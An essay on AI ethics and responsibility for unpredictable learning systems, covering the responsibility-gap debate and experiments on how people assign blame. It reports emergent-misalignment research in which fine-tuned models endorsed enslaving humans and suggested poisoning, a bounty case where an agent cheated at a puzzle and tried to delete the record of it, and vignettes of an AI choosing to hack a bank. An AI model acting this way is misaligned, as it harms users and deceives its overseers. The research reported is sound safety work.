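# Ethics for AI systems whose behaviour their designers cannot fully predict

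## What designers can and cannot predict, and what professional ethics asks of them

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn from data sometimes do things their designers neither intended nor foresaw. A chatbot turns abusive, or a driverless car fails to brake for someone crossing the road. The ethical questions are who should answer for the harm and what the designers owed other people before it happened. Engineers, doctors and soldiers have always faced similar questions because they work with things they only partly control, and their occupations have codes, licences and tribunals for the cases that go wrong. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists disagree about whether those arrangements are adequate for machines that learn.

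Much depends on how well a designer can predict what a learning system will do. Designers generally know a good deal about a system's average behaviour but much less about what it will do in a particular case, because of how they build these systems.

### Rules that nobody wrote

In ordinary software a programmer writes the rules. If a bank's program turns down every applicant under 18, some line of the code states that condition and some person typed it. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, has no such line. It is a long arithmetical formula with millions or billions of adjustable numbers in it, the weights. To make one tell cats from dogs, developers feed in a photograph, compare the output with the correct label, and compute a number (the loss) that measures the error. A further calculation finds, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would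 have made the loss smaller, and moves it that way:

new weight = old weight − step size × (rate at which the loss rises with that weight)

After millions of repetitions, the network labels new photographs correctly most of the time. Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn from text by the same procedure, predicting the next word or word fragment. Developers call this long first stage pretraining. A shorter stage, fine-tuning, then adjusts the model on a much smaller set of examples to fit it to a particular job.

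The code people write for a neural network specifies the layout of the formula and the procedure for adjusting it, but contains nothing about features such as whiskers. What the network has learned to respond to is spread across its weights. For that reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* describes machine learning as typically opaque even to experts, who may not know what pattern the system has found.

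Opacity matters more because designers cannot test a system on every kind of case it will meet. A second source of surprise is therefore any situation unlike the training data. A network trained to spot pedestrians in daylight pictures has learned a rule that works in daylight, but its training did not determine how that rule behaves in falling snow. Third, some systems keep changing their behaviour after entering service, so the system people use is no longer quite the one the designer tested. Finally, a system may interact with people or other systems in ways nobody planned. Two shop programs that each set a price slightly above the other's will drive the price of a second-hand book to absurd heights, although each works exactly as written. Hughes (2026), in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, reported the stranger finding that AI models can pick up violent tendencies from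 other models' training data, even when that data contains no reference to violence.

The distinction between these four matters because different people can address them. Whoever deploys a system can confine it to conditions like those it was trained on, and whoever lets it keep learning can turn that learning off. With interaction, there may be no single person who could have seen the whole.

### Wiener and Samuel

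The debate over whether a machine can surprise its maker is older than today's AI systems. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), who had founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), argued that "machines can and do transcend some of the limitations of their designers". He disagreed with the common belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it.

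Wiener's evidence was a program for playing checkers. It scored each possible move by giving numerical weights to factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces. From time to time it stopped playing, searched the record of past games for the weighting that best matched the won ones, and resumed play with it. After 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could beat the people who had programmed them. Wiener allowed that people can perhaps understand any machine they make, sooner or later. But the makers of a fast machine routinely understand it too late, like a driver who works out what the car is doing after it has hit the wall. He therefore advised being quite sure, before starting such a machine, that the purpose built into it is the purpose one really has. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because the bottles cannot be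 sold.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal that September. Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel* reproduces extracts in which he insisted that, malfunctions aside, "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer laid down. Samuel held to this view. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In draft comments on Wiener's work, Samuel (1981) still thought the fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings".

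Samuel and Wiener contradict each other less than their tone suggests. Samuel was making a claim about where a machine's behaviour comes from, and Wiener about what its maker knows and when. The claims can both be true of Samuel's checkers program, since every move followed from his rules even though he could not have predicted it. But they have opposite implications for blame. If Samuel is right, there is always a person behind the machine's act, which supports blaming that person. Wiener's claim weakens the case for blame, because the person may not have known in time what the machine would do.

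Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that did not go in looks weaker than it did sixty-odd years ago. Programmers of his day chose the features that the machine could weigh, whereas a modern network forms its own from more text than any person could read. One can still defend the claim, but what goes in now includes a great deal that no designer has looked at.

### Smooth averages, rough particulars

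*Predictability* needs splitting up before anyone can say whether AI has it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) described large models as a paradoxical combination: their average loss is predictable, while their specific capabilities and outputs are not. The predictable half rests on scaling laws. Researchers train a series of small models, plot the loss against the computing power used, and fit a curve, commonly of the form

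L(C) = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

where L is the loss, C the computing power, and L₀, a and b constants read off the small models. Extending the curve gives the approximate average error of a model many times larger before anybody has paid for it.

It is harder to predict what the larger model will be able to do. According to *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), scores on individual tasks may climb steadily with size, level off, or get worse, even while the average over many tasks follows a smooth curve. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. Forecasts are improving, and the method in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* predicted accuracy on 66 tasks 44% better than the standard curves. But even a perfect forecast of this kind only predicts a score. Designers could know that a model will answer 95% of medical questions correctly without knowing which patients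 will get a wrong answer. The unpredictability that matters for ethics is this inability to say in advance what a system will do in a particular situation.

Averages have a further weakness, which is that somebody has to have thought of measuring the thing in question.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, several of them at the nonprofit Truthful AI, described an effect they had found by accident and called emergent misalignment (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil*, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the model behind most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning the hole. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected. A less predictable result was that it rated its own alignment with human values at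 40 out of 100 when the researchers asked. They then tried some harmless questions. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AIs should enslave humans, and it suggested muffins with antifreeze in them to a user fed up with a husband. Its answers were malicious 20% of the time on a selection of questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set, while the original GPT-4o almost never produced such answers.

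The control experiments suggest that fine-tuning alone does not explain the misalignment. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that a model fine-tuned the same way on secure code showed no misalignment. Neither did a model trained on the same insecure answers when the users in the examples had asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Training on 500 distinct examples instead of 6,000 had little effect.

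Before publishing, the team described various experimental results to AI safety researchers and asked how surprising each would be. The Decoder reports that the respondents rated the actual results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This is decent evidence that the results were unexpected, though that is slightly weaker than a failed prediction, because the respondents rated outcomes described to them and were not asked to forecast what insecure code would do to a chatbot. Still, if specialists find an outcome surprising even when it is described to them, it seems unlikely that many would have thought of it unaided.

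The explanations came later and took some work, a sequence Wiener would have recognised. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. They then compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. Out of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most and narrowed these to ten that could increase or reduce misalignment. The most powerful corresponded to a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

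Others reject the persona explanation and say that the effect was never mysterious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, ran 822 test prompts through models before the harmful fine-tuning and measured how far the internal activity for each prompt lay from the average for the training examples. The closer a prompt lay, the worse the answers were after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This strong correlation undercuts the idea of a wholesale change of character. However, it applies to groups of up to 20 prompts, in settings that researchers chose because they knew the training data was harmful. The finding therefore helps designers predict where damage will be worst once they already suspect it.

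It is harder to look at a dataset and predict that fine-tuning a model on it will cause trouble. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) contains more than 5,000 questions of this type, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure. Its main score is how often a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where fine-tuning produced the failure than to one where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading AI models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65, while a purpose-built forecaster reached 0.80. That forecaster combined a close reading of the dataset with data on how often the failure had followed earlier fine-tuning and how often the model already picked the bad answer before fine-tuning. It was still wrong about three times in ten on a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes. The failures were also choices on multiple-choice questions,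 a stand-in for what a model does in open conversation.

The percentages call for caution. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, re-scored identical answers under different grading arrangements and got misalignment rates ranging from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a small model on odd but harmless material, such as unpopular tastes in art and music, and about 5% of its coherent answers were misaligned, close to the 5.9% in the original experiment. The secure-code control only partly answers the worry that odd training data is enough to produce such a rate, since secure code is not odd. Rates well above 5% are common, though. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. But *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that a single rate may not show which behaviours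 changed, and two models with the same rate may misbehave quite differently.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) goes further and calls the whole effect brittle. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but much of the improvement came from differences in the length of the answers. For designers, this brittleness is arguably a reason to worry more, although it is usually taken as a reason to worry less. An effect that comes and goes with the length of the training answers is harder to anticipate than a robust one.

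### Finding out by watching

If designers cannot tell what a system will do from its code, and can tell only partly from its training data, they have to watch how it behaves. From 5 August to 9 September 2025, the research group Palisade offered prizes for reproducible cases of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. *Misalignment Bounty* (Turtayev, Fedorova and colleagues, 2025) reports 295 submissions and nine awards. The top award was for a case in which an agent cheated at a puzzle and then tried to delete the file recording the cheating. Entrants could refine their prompts until an agent misbehaved, so the collection shows that such behaviour is possible but cannot be used to estimate how often it happens.

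Fundación Bankinter's *Ethics in Embodied AI* summarises a proposal by Iyad Rahwan, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, that researchers study machines as biologists study animals, by observing what they do among people and other machines. He adapts four questions that the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen asked about any behaviour. Applied to a machine, they are what mechanism produces the behaviour, how it develops over time, how the machine interacts with others, and what its long-run effect on society might be. In his team's experimental games, learning programs became cooperative or competitive depending on the environment in which they had trained, which nobody would discover by inspecting one program on its own. The method does not assume that machines have minds, though sceptics worry that the comparison with animals invites people to think they do. For designers,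 the practical consequence is that someone must keep observing a product after its release, because some behaviour appears only in use.

### A dog, a gate and five terms

That "someone" raises the question of responsibility, a word that ordinary speech uses for several different ideas. Suppose a family's dog, which has never hurt anyone, gets out through the garden gate and bites a postal worker.

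*Culpability* means deserving blame for a wrong, and it normally requires knowledge and control. An owner is culpable if they knew the latch was broken and did nothing, but not if a stranger opened the gate in the night. *Accountability* is the duty to explain and justify one's conduct to others, and the owner has it in both cases. The postal worker may fairly demand to know what happened, whether or not the owner is to blame.

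*Negligence* is a legal term for failing to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. A dog owner who leaves a latch broken is a plain case. Harm is *foreseeable* if a reasonable person in the owner's place would have expected that kind of harm, though not its exact form. Being unable to predict the day or the victim is no defence, because everybody knows that loose dogs sometimes bite. *Strict liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm without proof of fault. Under the dog-bite statutes of many American states, the owner pays even if the latch was sound and the dog had never bitten anyone. The victim is compensated without the law having to settle whether anyone did wrong.

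The dog also shows that a harm can be foreseeable even when the specific event is unpredictable, since its owner can foresee that it might bite someone without being able to predict a particular bite. Most failures of learning systems are similar. A designer's plea that nobody could have known that a particular system would do a particular thing is usually beside the point in negligence law, which considers whether the kind of harm was foreseeable. Emergent misalignment was an exception for a time. A company that fine-tuned a chatbot on insecure code in 2024 could reasonably say that no developer would have expected it to recommend poisoning a husband. A company that does the same at the end of 2026 still cannot predict which answers will go wrong, but it can foresee the kind of harm because published research now describes it. Some philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when harm occurs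 and nobody had the knowledge or control that culpability requires.

### What makes a profession

Professional ethics is mostly about what someone must do before any harm occurs, whereas blame and compensation come afterwards. It applies to professions, whose members have specialised knowledge that clients cannot check for themselves and whose mistakes can do serious harm. A patient, for example, has to trust the surgeon. In return for that trust, and often for a legal monopoly on the work, members accept long training, a code of conduct that places the public's safety above an employer's wishes, and a body that can discipline them or take away their licence.

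Professionals often know how frequently an outcome occurs without knowing in which cases it will occur. A doctor who prescribes a drug may know that one patient in a thousand will react badly, but not which one. Under medical ethics, the doctor may still prescribe it, but should know the evidence, tell the patient about the risk, watch for the reaction and report it. Each of these duties applies, with little adjustment, to the designer of a learning system. Side effects that nobody has anticipated are harder to handle, and for these medicine relies on reporting schemes and on regulators who can withdraw a drug from sale.

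It is doubtful whether AI developers belong to a profession in this sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that professional ethics is an established field in information technology, and mentions a code for AI engineers, modelled on those for doctors, as one option. Computing already has codes, the best known from the Association for Computing Machinery, but it lacks the other institutions that regulate a profession. Almost no country requires a licence to train a neural network, so a developer whom a computing society expels for misconduct can legally continue the same work.

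## Four learning machines from 2004 and the argument for a responsibility gap

The term *responsibility gap* comes from Andreas Matthias's 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel in Germany, was mainly concerned with machines that keep learning while people use them. A few such machines were already on the market.

Matthias starts with machines that do not learn. The manual describes what such a machine will do, and an operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same reasoning applies to a candle, although its instructions are unwritten. People who burn their house down with a candle are to blame, but the maker is at fault if the candle explodes.

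Accidents that are nobody's fault already happen. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars by radio, with a sandstorm blowing and each signal taking 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle fell into a hole, nobody would blame the technician, and society would bear the loss. Matthias claims that learning machines will cause a growing number of such accidents, and that existing morality and law have no good way of dealing with this.

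### A rover, a lift, a microscope and a robot dog

Matthias then gives the Mars vehicle a navigation system that learns. Each time the vehicle crosses a stretch of ground, it stores a video image of the terrain and an estimate of how hard the crossing was, and it later steers around ground that resembles the difficult patches. If it still falls into a hole, no command from the operator led it there. The programmer can reply that the method was reasonable, the code was correct, and the vehicle acted on experience it gathered on Mars, after it had left the programmer's control.

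The lift example is closer to everyday life. Companies such as Otis and Schindler were already selling systems that learn a building's traffic and adjust themselves to shorten waits. During a week-long conference on the 34th floor, for instance, such a system should learn to park idle lifts there, and stop doing so when the conference ends. It learns by trial and error, so it must make some errors. Matthias imagines a lift leaving an important executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costing a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove mathematically that waiting times will approach the minimum in the long run, but it cannot predict what the lift will do on a given afternoon, because the lift has changed its own settings since it was installed.

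Matthias's medical case is a real research system that used neural networks to find lung cancer cells in microscope images of biopsies. It was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, such as poor rural areas. The designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer and accepted more false alarms in return. A false alarm will not kill a healthy patient but can cause considerable expense and distress. He rejects the obvious remedy of having an expert check each result, because a clinic with an expert would not need the machine.

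The last machine is Aibo, the robot dog that Sony had sold since 1999. Aibo could learn words and, in Sony's experiments, new ways of walking. Matthias supposes that a more advanced version learns to gallop because this saves battery power, and injures a small child while galloping around the flat. He asks whether the manufacturer is responsible, or the parents who switched the robot on, or nobody.

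Some of these examples support Matthias's argument better than others. The lift fits best, because its maker cannot tell what it will do next. The rover fits too, although its failure would harm only the space agency that sent it. The cancer classifier fits poorly, because its designers knew about the false alarms before anybody used it. Matthias excuses its programmer for having done the best that anyone could, but that is a point about due care and has little to do with unpredictability. The dog is also a weak example, because it is easy to foresee that a robot that runs around a flat and experiments with its gait may knock over a child.

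### The argument in six steps

Matthias does not number his premises, but his reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. People have enough control over a machine only if they can predict what it will do.
3. Nobody can predict what a learning machine will do in a particular situation.
4. So there is some harm done by learning machines for which nobody is responsible.
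5. Society is not going to give these machines up.
6. So society must find some new way of dealing with that harm.

He takes the first premise from the philosophers John Fischer and Martin Ravizza, and reads it as saying that responsible people know the particular facts surrounding their action and can choose freely among alternatives. He defends the fifth by arguing that planetary exploration, traffic control and automated diagnosis are too complicated for programs with fixed rules, and that most citizens would not accept leaving such tasks undone. He also assumes without argument that the machine cannot bear the responsibility itself. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which causes problems later.

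Much of the article defends the third premise by describing how programmers have gradually lost control of their products. The programmer of ordinary software, whom Matthias calls a coder, writes every statement, can explain how it works and can find and fix any error. An expert system is a program that draws conclusions from a stored list of rules. Its programmer no longer decides the order in which things happen, but can still read the rules and correct a wrong one. A neural network contains no rules to read, so its makers have to test it to find out what it has learned. Reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method used in the lifts, lets the system keep changing while in use, so earlier test results may no longer hold. In genetic programming, a simulated process of evolution writes the program. Robots and software agents also act out of their makers' sight, and a maker may hear of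 a fault long after it occurs. By this point the coder has become a "creator of software organisms", and much of the control has passed to the machine's surroundings and the people it encounters.

This is a fair description of what happened to programming, and the change has gone further in the networks of 2026. But the second premise is doubtful. Someone who throws bricks off a roof into a crowded street cannot predict whether they will hit anyone, or whom, but is plainly responsible for the injuries. The thrower controls whether to throw the bricks. A lift manufacturer similarly controls whether to install a learning lift, how much the lift may experiment, and whether a fixed rule overrides it when someone has waited too long.

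In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) criticise the same part of the argument on other grounds. They cite evidence from the cognitive sciences that humans also have limited knowledge of, and control over, what they are doing, and they call these two conditions a red herring in the debate about AI. If they are right, a standard of control strict enough to excuse the lift manufacturer would also excuse much ordinary human conduct.

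Matthias noticed part of the difficulty. In a footnote, he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* lifts of this type if the manual does not properly warn of the dangers. He calls this "a different point" and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. He is right that it is different, since blaming someone for releasing a machine is not the same as blaming them for what it did on the 34th floor. But most of his critics later based their replies on responsibility for releasing the machine.

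### A thousand lifts

In another footnote, Matthias concedes that a maker may be able to predict a learning machine's behaviour statistically, for example that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their optimal performance. He replies that such a figure does not rule out errors and is therefore "not a useful answer to the responsibility question".

Suppose a manufacturer has 1,000 learning lifts in service and knows that each has a 0.2% chance, in any given year, of stranding somebody for half an hour. (The figures are invented.) The expected number of failures in a year is

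1,000 × 0.002 = 2

and the chance of at least one, if the lifts fail independently of each other, is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 0.86

Over ten years, the expected number of failures is 20, and the chance of having none is about two in a billion. But any one building has only about a 2% chance of a failure in that time.

Matthias is right that none of this identifies the lift, the day or the executive. But the manufacturer can be practically certain that its lifts will strand *somebody*, and that is enough to make the harm foreseeable for the purposes of negligence. The manufacturer can also act on this knowledge, for example by adding a fixed rule that sends a lift to any floor where a person has been waiting for five minutes. If the rule is inexpensive and would prevent most of the failures, a manufacturer that leaves it out has been careless, even if it could not predict what would happen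 on the 34th floor.

Now suppose the manufacturer has taken every reasonable precaution and the two failures a year still happen. The statistics then don't establish who is to blame, and perhaps nobody is, but we can use them to calculate the cost of compensating the victims. If a stranding does £5,000 worth of damage on average, compensation comes to £10,000 a year, or £10 per lift, which the manufacturer can add to the price. Strict liability would require the manufacturer to pay this compensation without anybody being found at fault. So statistics can settle who legally has to pay even when they don't settle who is morally culpable. Matthias misses this because he runs the two questions together.

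The assumption of independence may be wrong, since lifts that run the same software may share the same faults. In the extreme case, all 1,000 lifts fail together or not at all. The expected number of failures is still two a year, but there is now a 0.2% chance each year that every lift strands someone. A manufacturer that knows only the average cannot tell whether failures are independent or shared, and the two cases call for different precautions.

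### When the learning stops

The calculation also assumes that the failure rate is constant. A lift that keeps altering its own settings may not have a constant rate, so Matthias has a better case here. He notes that nobody can fully check a constantly changing system, even indirectly, because the results apply to a version that may no longer exist.

Developers of many AI systems, however, finish training a network before they put it into service. A chatbot's weights, for example, commonly stay the same between releases, and the company decides when to replace them. Such a company cannot argue, as the rover's programmer could, that the machine changed through experience after release, because people are using the same system the company tested. If the company has kept a record of what the user typed, it can often reproduce a failure and look for the cause, and after the first few complaints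 it can hardly claim that the next one was unexpected.

Part of the argument still applies to a network with fixed weights. Such a network is still opaque and will meet situations unlike its training data. It can also behave in new ways because it receives new material, as when an AI agent reads a web page that its makers have never seen. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, some authors trace responsibility gaps to this kind of opacity and complexity, whether or not the system is still learning. The third premise, about prediction in a particular situation, is therefore as true of fixed networks as of changing ones. The claim that nobody had enough control is much less plausible for a fixed network, because a company picked that version, saw its test results and chose to release it.

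### Nothing to fill, or somebody further back

Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, describes responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can accommodate new technology. According to *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, his core argument is that there is no gap whether or not one can trace the harm to a human being. If one can, that person is responsible. If one cannot, and the machine is not the sort of thing anybody can sensibly blame, then it was a mistake to demand a responsible party. Tigard also suggests, more contentiously, that people may sometimes be right to hold a machine itself responsible, at least in certain senses of the word.

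The either-or argument is hard to fault as logic, but it leaves Tigard closer to Matthias than it appears to. Matthias wanted to avoid the injustice of holding people responsible for what they could not control. Tigard agrees that if no human being is responsible, we should not look for someone to blame. Both would give the stranded executive the same answer. They disagree about whether morality and law need to change in response, which the either-or argument does not settle.

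Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, also deny that there are responsibility gaps. They develop the case further in *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024), which defines a gap as a situation in which a machine has done something for which blame is fitting, although no human can be blamed for it. They argue that this is incoherent. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone, and there can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it. So wherever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and the two parts of the definition contradict each other.

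This argument only works against people who accept the definition. Someone who says only that a machine did harm and nobody can fairly be blamed has not contradicted themselves. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive when they explain why people see gaps where there are none. Sometimes the harm was simply an accident. At other times people overlook indirect blame. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly at the moment of the crash, but is to blame for getting into the car. The blame may also belong to someone else, such as a person who sabotaged the brakes. With autonomous machines, any blame belongs to those who made the machine's actions possible, including designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators.

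They also object to a common way of measuring how much blame is due. Writers on the subject often argue that a human who did what the machine did would be guilty of something, and conclude that there is blame left over. But a machine that cannot respond to moral reasons is more like a young child than an adult, and people accept that young children are not to blame for what they do.

In place of the responsibility gap, they propose a *control gap*, which exists when a machine's actual control falls short of the moral control it ought to have or imitate. The test is whether the machine exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. A drunk driver exposes others to such a risk, but a careful driver briefly blinded by the sun does not, even if the crash is terrible. The acceptable risk may be lower for machines than for people. Control gaps matter before anyone gets hurt, and the people behind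 the machine have a duty to close them, for instance by improving the machine, letting a human operator intervene, adding safety barriers or restricting where the machine can go. For the learning lift, the five-minute rule would be such a barrier.

This seems an advance, because it directs attention to things that designers can change. It is less clear how to decide what risk is acceptable. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks say that if an accident is blameless, the risk was acceptable, and that if a machine poses an unacceptable risk, its makers are in principle to blame. These statements don't help someone decide whether the lift manufacturer is blameworthy, since each relies on the other. The answer has to come from elsewhere, such as a regulator's limit or the record of comparable machines.

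### Would it matter?

A more relaxed position is that gaps may exist but are not very worrying. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks those who believe in gaps to say exactly when one arises. For him, there is a gap only if it would be unfair to blame anyone for what the machine did, and unfair *because* the machine acted autonomously. He then describes an engineer who builds an autonomous vehicle alone. Once she has sent it out, she can neither control it nor predict precisely what it will do, and she has made no effort to identify or reduce the risks. It injures some bystanders. The engineer is clearly to blame, even though the vehicle was unpredictable. If gaps exist, then, they exist only where nobody was careless or malicious.

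Königs therefore seems to see no basis for the fear that gaps would encourage bad behaviour, which the philosopher Robert Sparrow had raised about war crimes. Careless developers would still face blame, claims for damages and punishment, so they would have a reason to be careful. He adds that it might be fair to make people pay for damage even when they do not deserve blame.

Königs's challenge is harder to meet than it looks. A defender of the gap would have to find conduct that is blameworthy when it leads a conventional machine to do harm but innocent when it leads an autonomous one to do the same. The obvious candidate fails this test, namely the lift manufacturer that tested its product, warned its customers, installed the five-minute rule and still had an accident. A careful manufacturer of ordinary lifts also has accidents now and then, and nobody is to blame for those either, because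 the same care excuses both manufacturers.

Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that Königs cannot consistently accept that there is a responsibility gap and deny that it is a problem. Champagne argues that admitting a gap in responsibility means admitting a problem, just as calling an event a calamity implies that it was bad. If being able to assign responsibility is good, he reasons, then lacking that ability is bad. Königs anticipated this reply in a footnote, where he says that if a responsibility gap is a problem by definition, his claim is simply that there are no responsibility gaps. Champagne quotes the footnote and says he would count that as progress, so their disagreement is partly about what "responsibility gap" means.

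Champagne's more substantial objection is that Königs wants engineers to foresee and limit the harm, when nobody can foresee what a truly autonomous agent will do. Champagne compares such a robot to the revolver in the film *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, whose bullets are cartoon cowboys that can choose their own direction, and asks whether anyone would issue it to the police. He thinks companies should either keep such machines off the market or publicly accept the consequences in advance.

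This objection depends on a very demanding idea of autonomy. Champagne says that only autonomy in a strict sense, something like free will, produces responsibility gaps, and that a robot was not truly autonomous if its manufacturer had any input into the particular act. He also says that nobody has yet built robots that make their own decisions. Yet he defends Matthias's lift as a real example of the problem, even though a lift that shortens waiting times does not have free will and its manufacturer has had a good deal of input into everything it does. Either the lift does not produce a responsibility gap, or gaps do not require strict autonomy, in which case Königs can fairly ask what precautions the manufacturer took. The revolver example supports the same point against Champagne, since an officer who knew about the bullets and fired anyway would deserve a large share of the blame.

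### Answering without being at fault

So far the debate has been about blame. Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, instead takes responsibility to mean answerability, which is much the same as accountability. He proposes that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong. On this account too many people are responsible, which is the opposite of Matthias's conclusion.

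Kiener's model is a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. Nobody should blame the driver, but if he called the death unfortunate and drove off, as if it had nothing to do with him, he would be treating the child's parents with contempt. Kiener argues that the parents have a right to an answer, even if it is only that the driver was careful and is sorry. He draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that when people fail to do what they had reason to do, that reason becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a father who cannot take his children to the beach as promised should take them the next day, or at least apologise. The driver had every reason not to hit anyone, and now that he has, explaining himself is part of the next best thing.

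Kiener then applies this to a driverless car. Its software, written by an engineer called Carol, speeds up when the road looks clear and occasionally mistakes a short gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car accelerates, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash, and neither Carol nor Dan is at fault. Kiener holds that both are answerable, as are any testers, interface designers and safety consultants whose work contributed. Each person's responsibility does not shrink because others share it. A larger contribution may create a stronger duty to answer, but even a small one creates some duty. If Carol had written only a faulty backup system that never switched on, she would have nothing to answer for, because her work would have played no part in the crash.

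This changes the subject less than one might expect, even though Matthias was worried about culpability. He begins his article with two meanings of "responsible": being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs when asked, and being a proper target of reactions such as resentment and praise. Learning machines threaten only the second. The lift manufacturer can still explain why it chose a learning system, what tests it ran and what it knew about the failures, and Kiener gives a good reason why it should have to.

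The victims gain less. Being answerable does not oblige anyone to pay, and someone who can show that they took due care escapes blame. An injured pedestrian might receive sincere explanations from a dozen blameless people and still have to pay the hospital bill. Kiener recognises that dealing with so many answerable people is difficult in practice, and regards this as the real challenge that AI presents.

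### A concept in two pieces

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) compares the definitions of "responsibility gap" in use after two decades and concludes that the concept is defective. He would replace it with two others. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is the difficulty of finding out who is to blame. A *control misalignment* exists when control over a machine is not distributed as it should be.

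Veluwenkamp's control misalignment continues his work with Hindriks, but his epistemic gap is more of a departure. Their joint paper of 2024 treated the difficulty of working out who did what in a complicated system as only an obstacle to blame, and set it aside for what they considered the deeper issue. Veluwenkamp now treats that obstacle as one of the two problems worth naming. This is probably the better approach for most real accidents. Crash investigators start with an opaque network, several companies and incomplete records, without knowing whether anyone was at fault. Better record-keeping would help them whichever philosopher is right. Splitting the concept has become fairly common, and an earlier proposal had already distinguished four gaps.

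### Whom lay people blame

All these philosophers rely on judgements about cases, and researchers can test whether other people share them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, March 2026) reports five online experiments with British and American participants. Everyone read a short story in which hacking techniques are used to take millions of dollars from accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank. The story involves a user called Henry Brown and a powerful AI system that millions of people use. Participants rated both Brown and the AI from 0 to 100 on how far each had caused the loss, how much blame each deserved and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also judged how likely the loss would have been without each one's contribution.

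The first experiment had 50 participants. In its scenario, Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides on its own to hack the bank. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 and Brown's at 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, at 68 compared with 38 for Brown. Philosophers in this debate mostly assume that it is inappropriate to blame a machine, but the participants were evidently quite willing to do so.

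The next two experiments, with about 160 people each, varied who decided what. In some versions the AI gives the instructions and Brown does the hacking.

| What happens in the story | Average blame for Brown | Average blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| Brown asks for money, and the AI chooses hacking | 50 | 74 |
| The AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49 | 73 |
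| The AI tells Brown to hack the bank, and he does | 87 | 57 |
| The AI asks for money, and Brown chooses hacking | 94 | 26 |

When Brown and the AI both intended the crime, participants blamed Brown more, whether he gave the order or carried it out. When only one of them had chosen the crime, participants put most of the blame on that one, but they gave Brown a higher score than the AI for the same choice (94 versus 74). It made almost no difference whether the AI had chosen only the method or the goal as well. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people think a person who follows orders could have refused, but see an AI that follows the same orders as a tool with little freedom to do so.

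Blame also depends on how the story describes the machine. In another experiment, the AI consisted of a language model that made the plan and a separate tool that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, his average blame fell from 50 to 28, although he had done the same thing as before. Participants could give everybody a high score, so the task didn't force this drop. A company could presumably make its customers look somewhat less guilty, or its product somewhat more guilty, by changing how it describes the product's parts.

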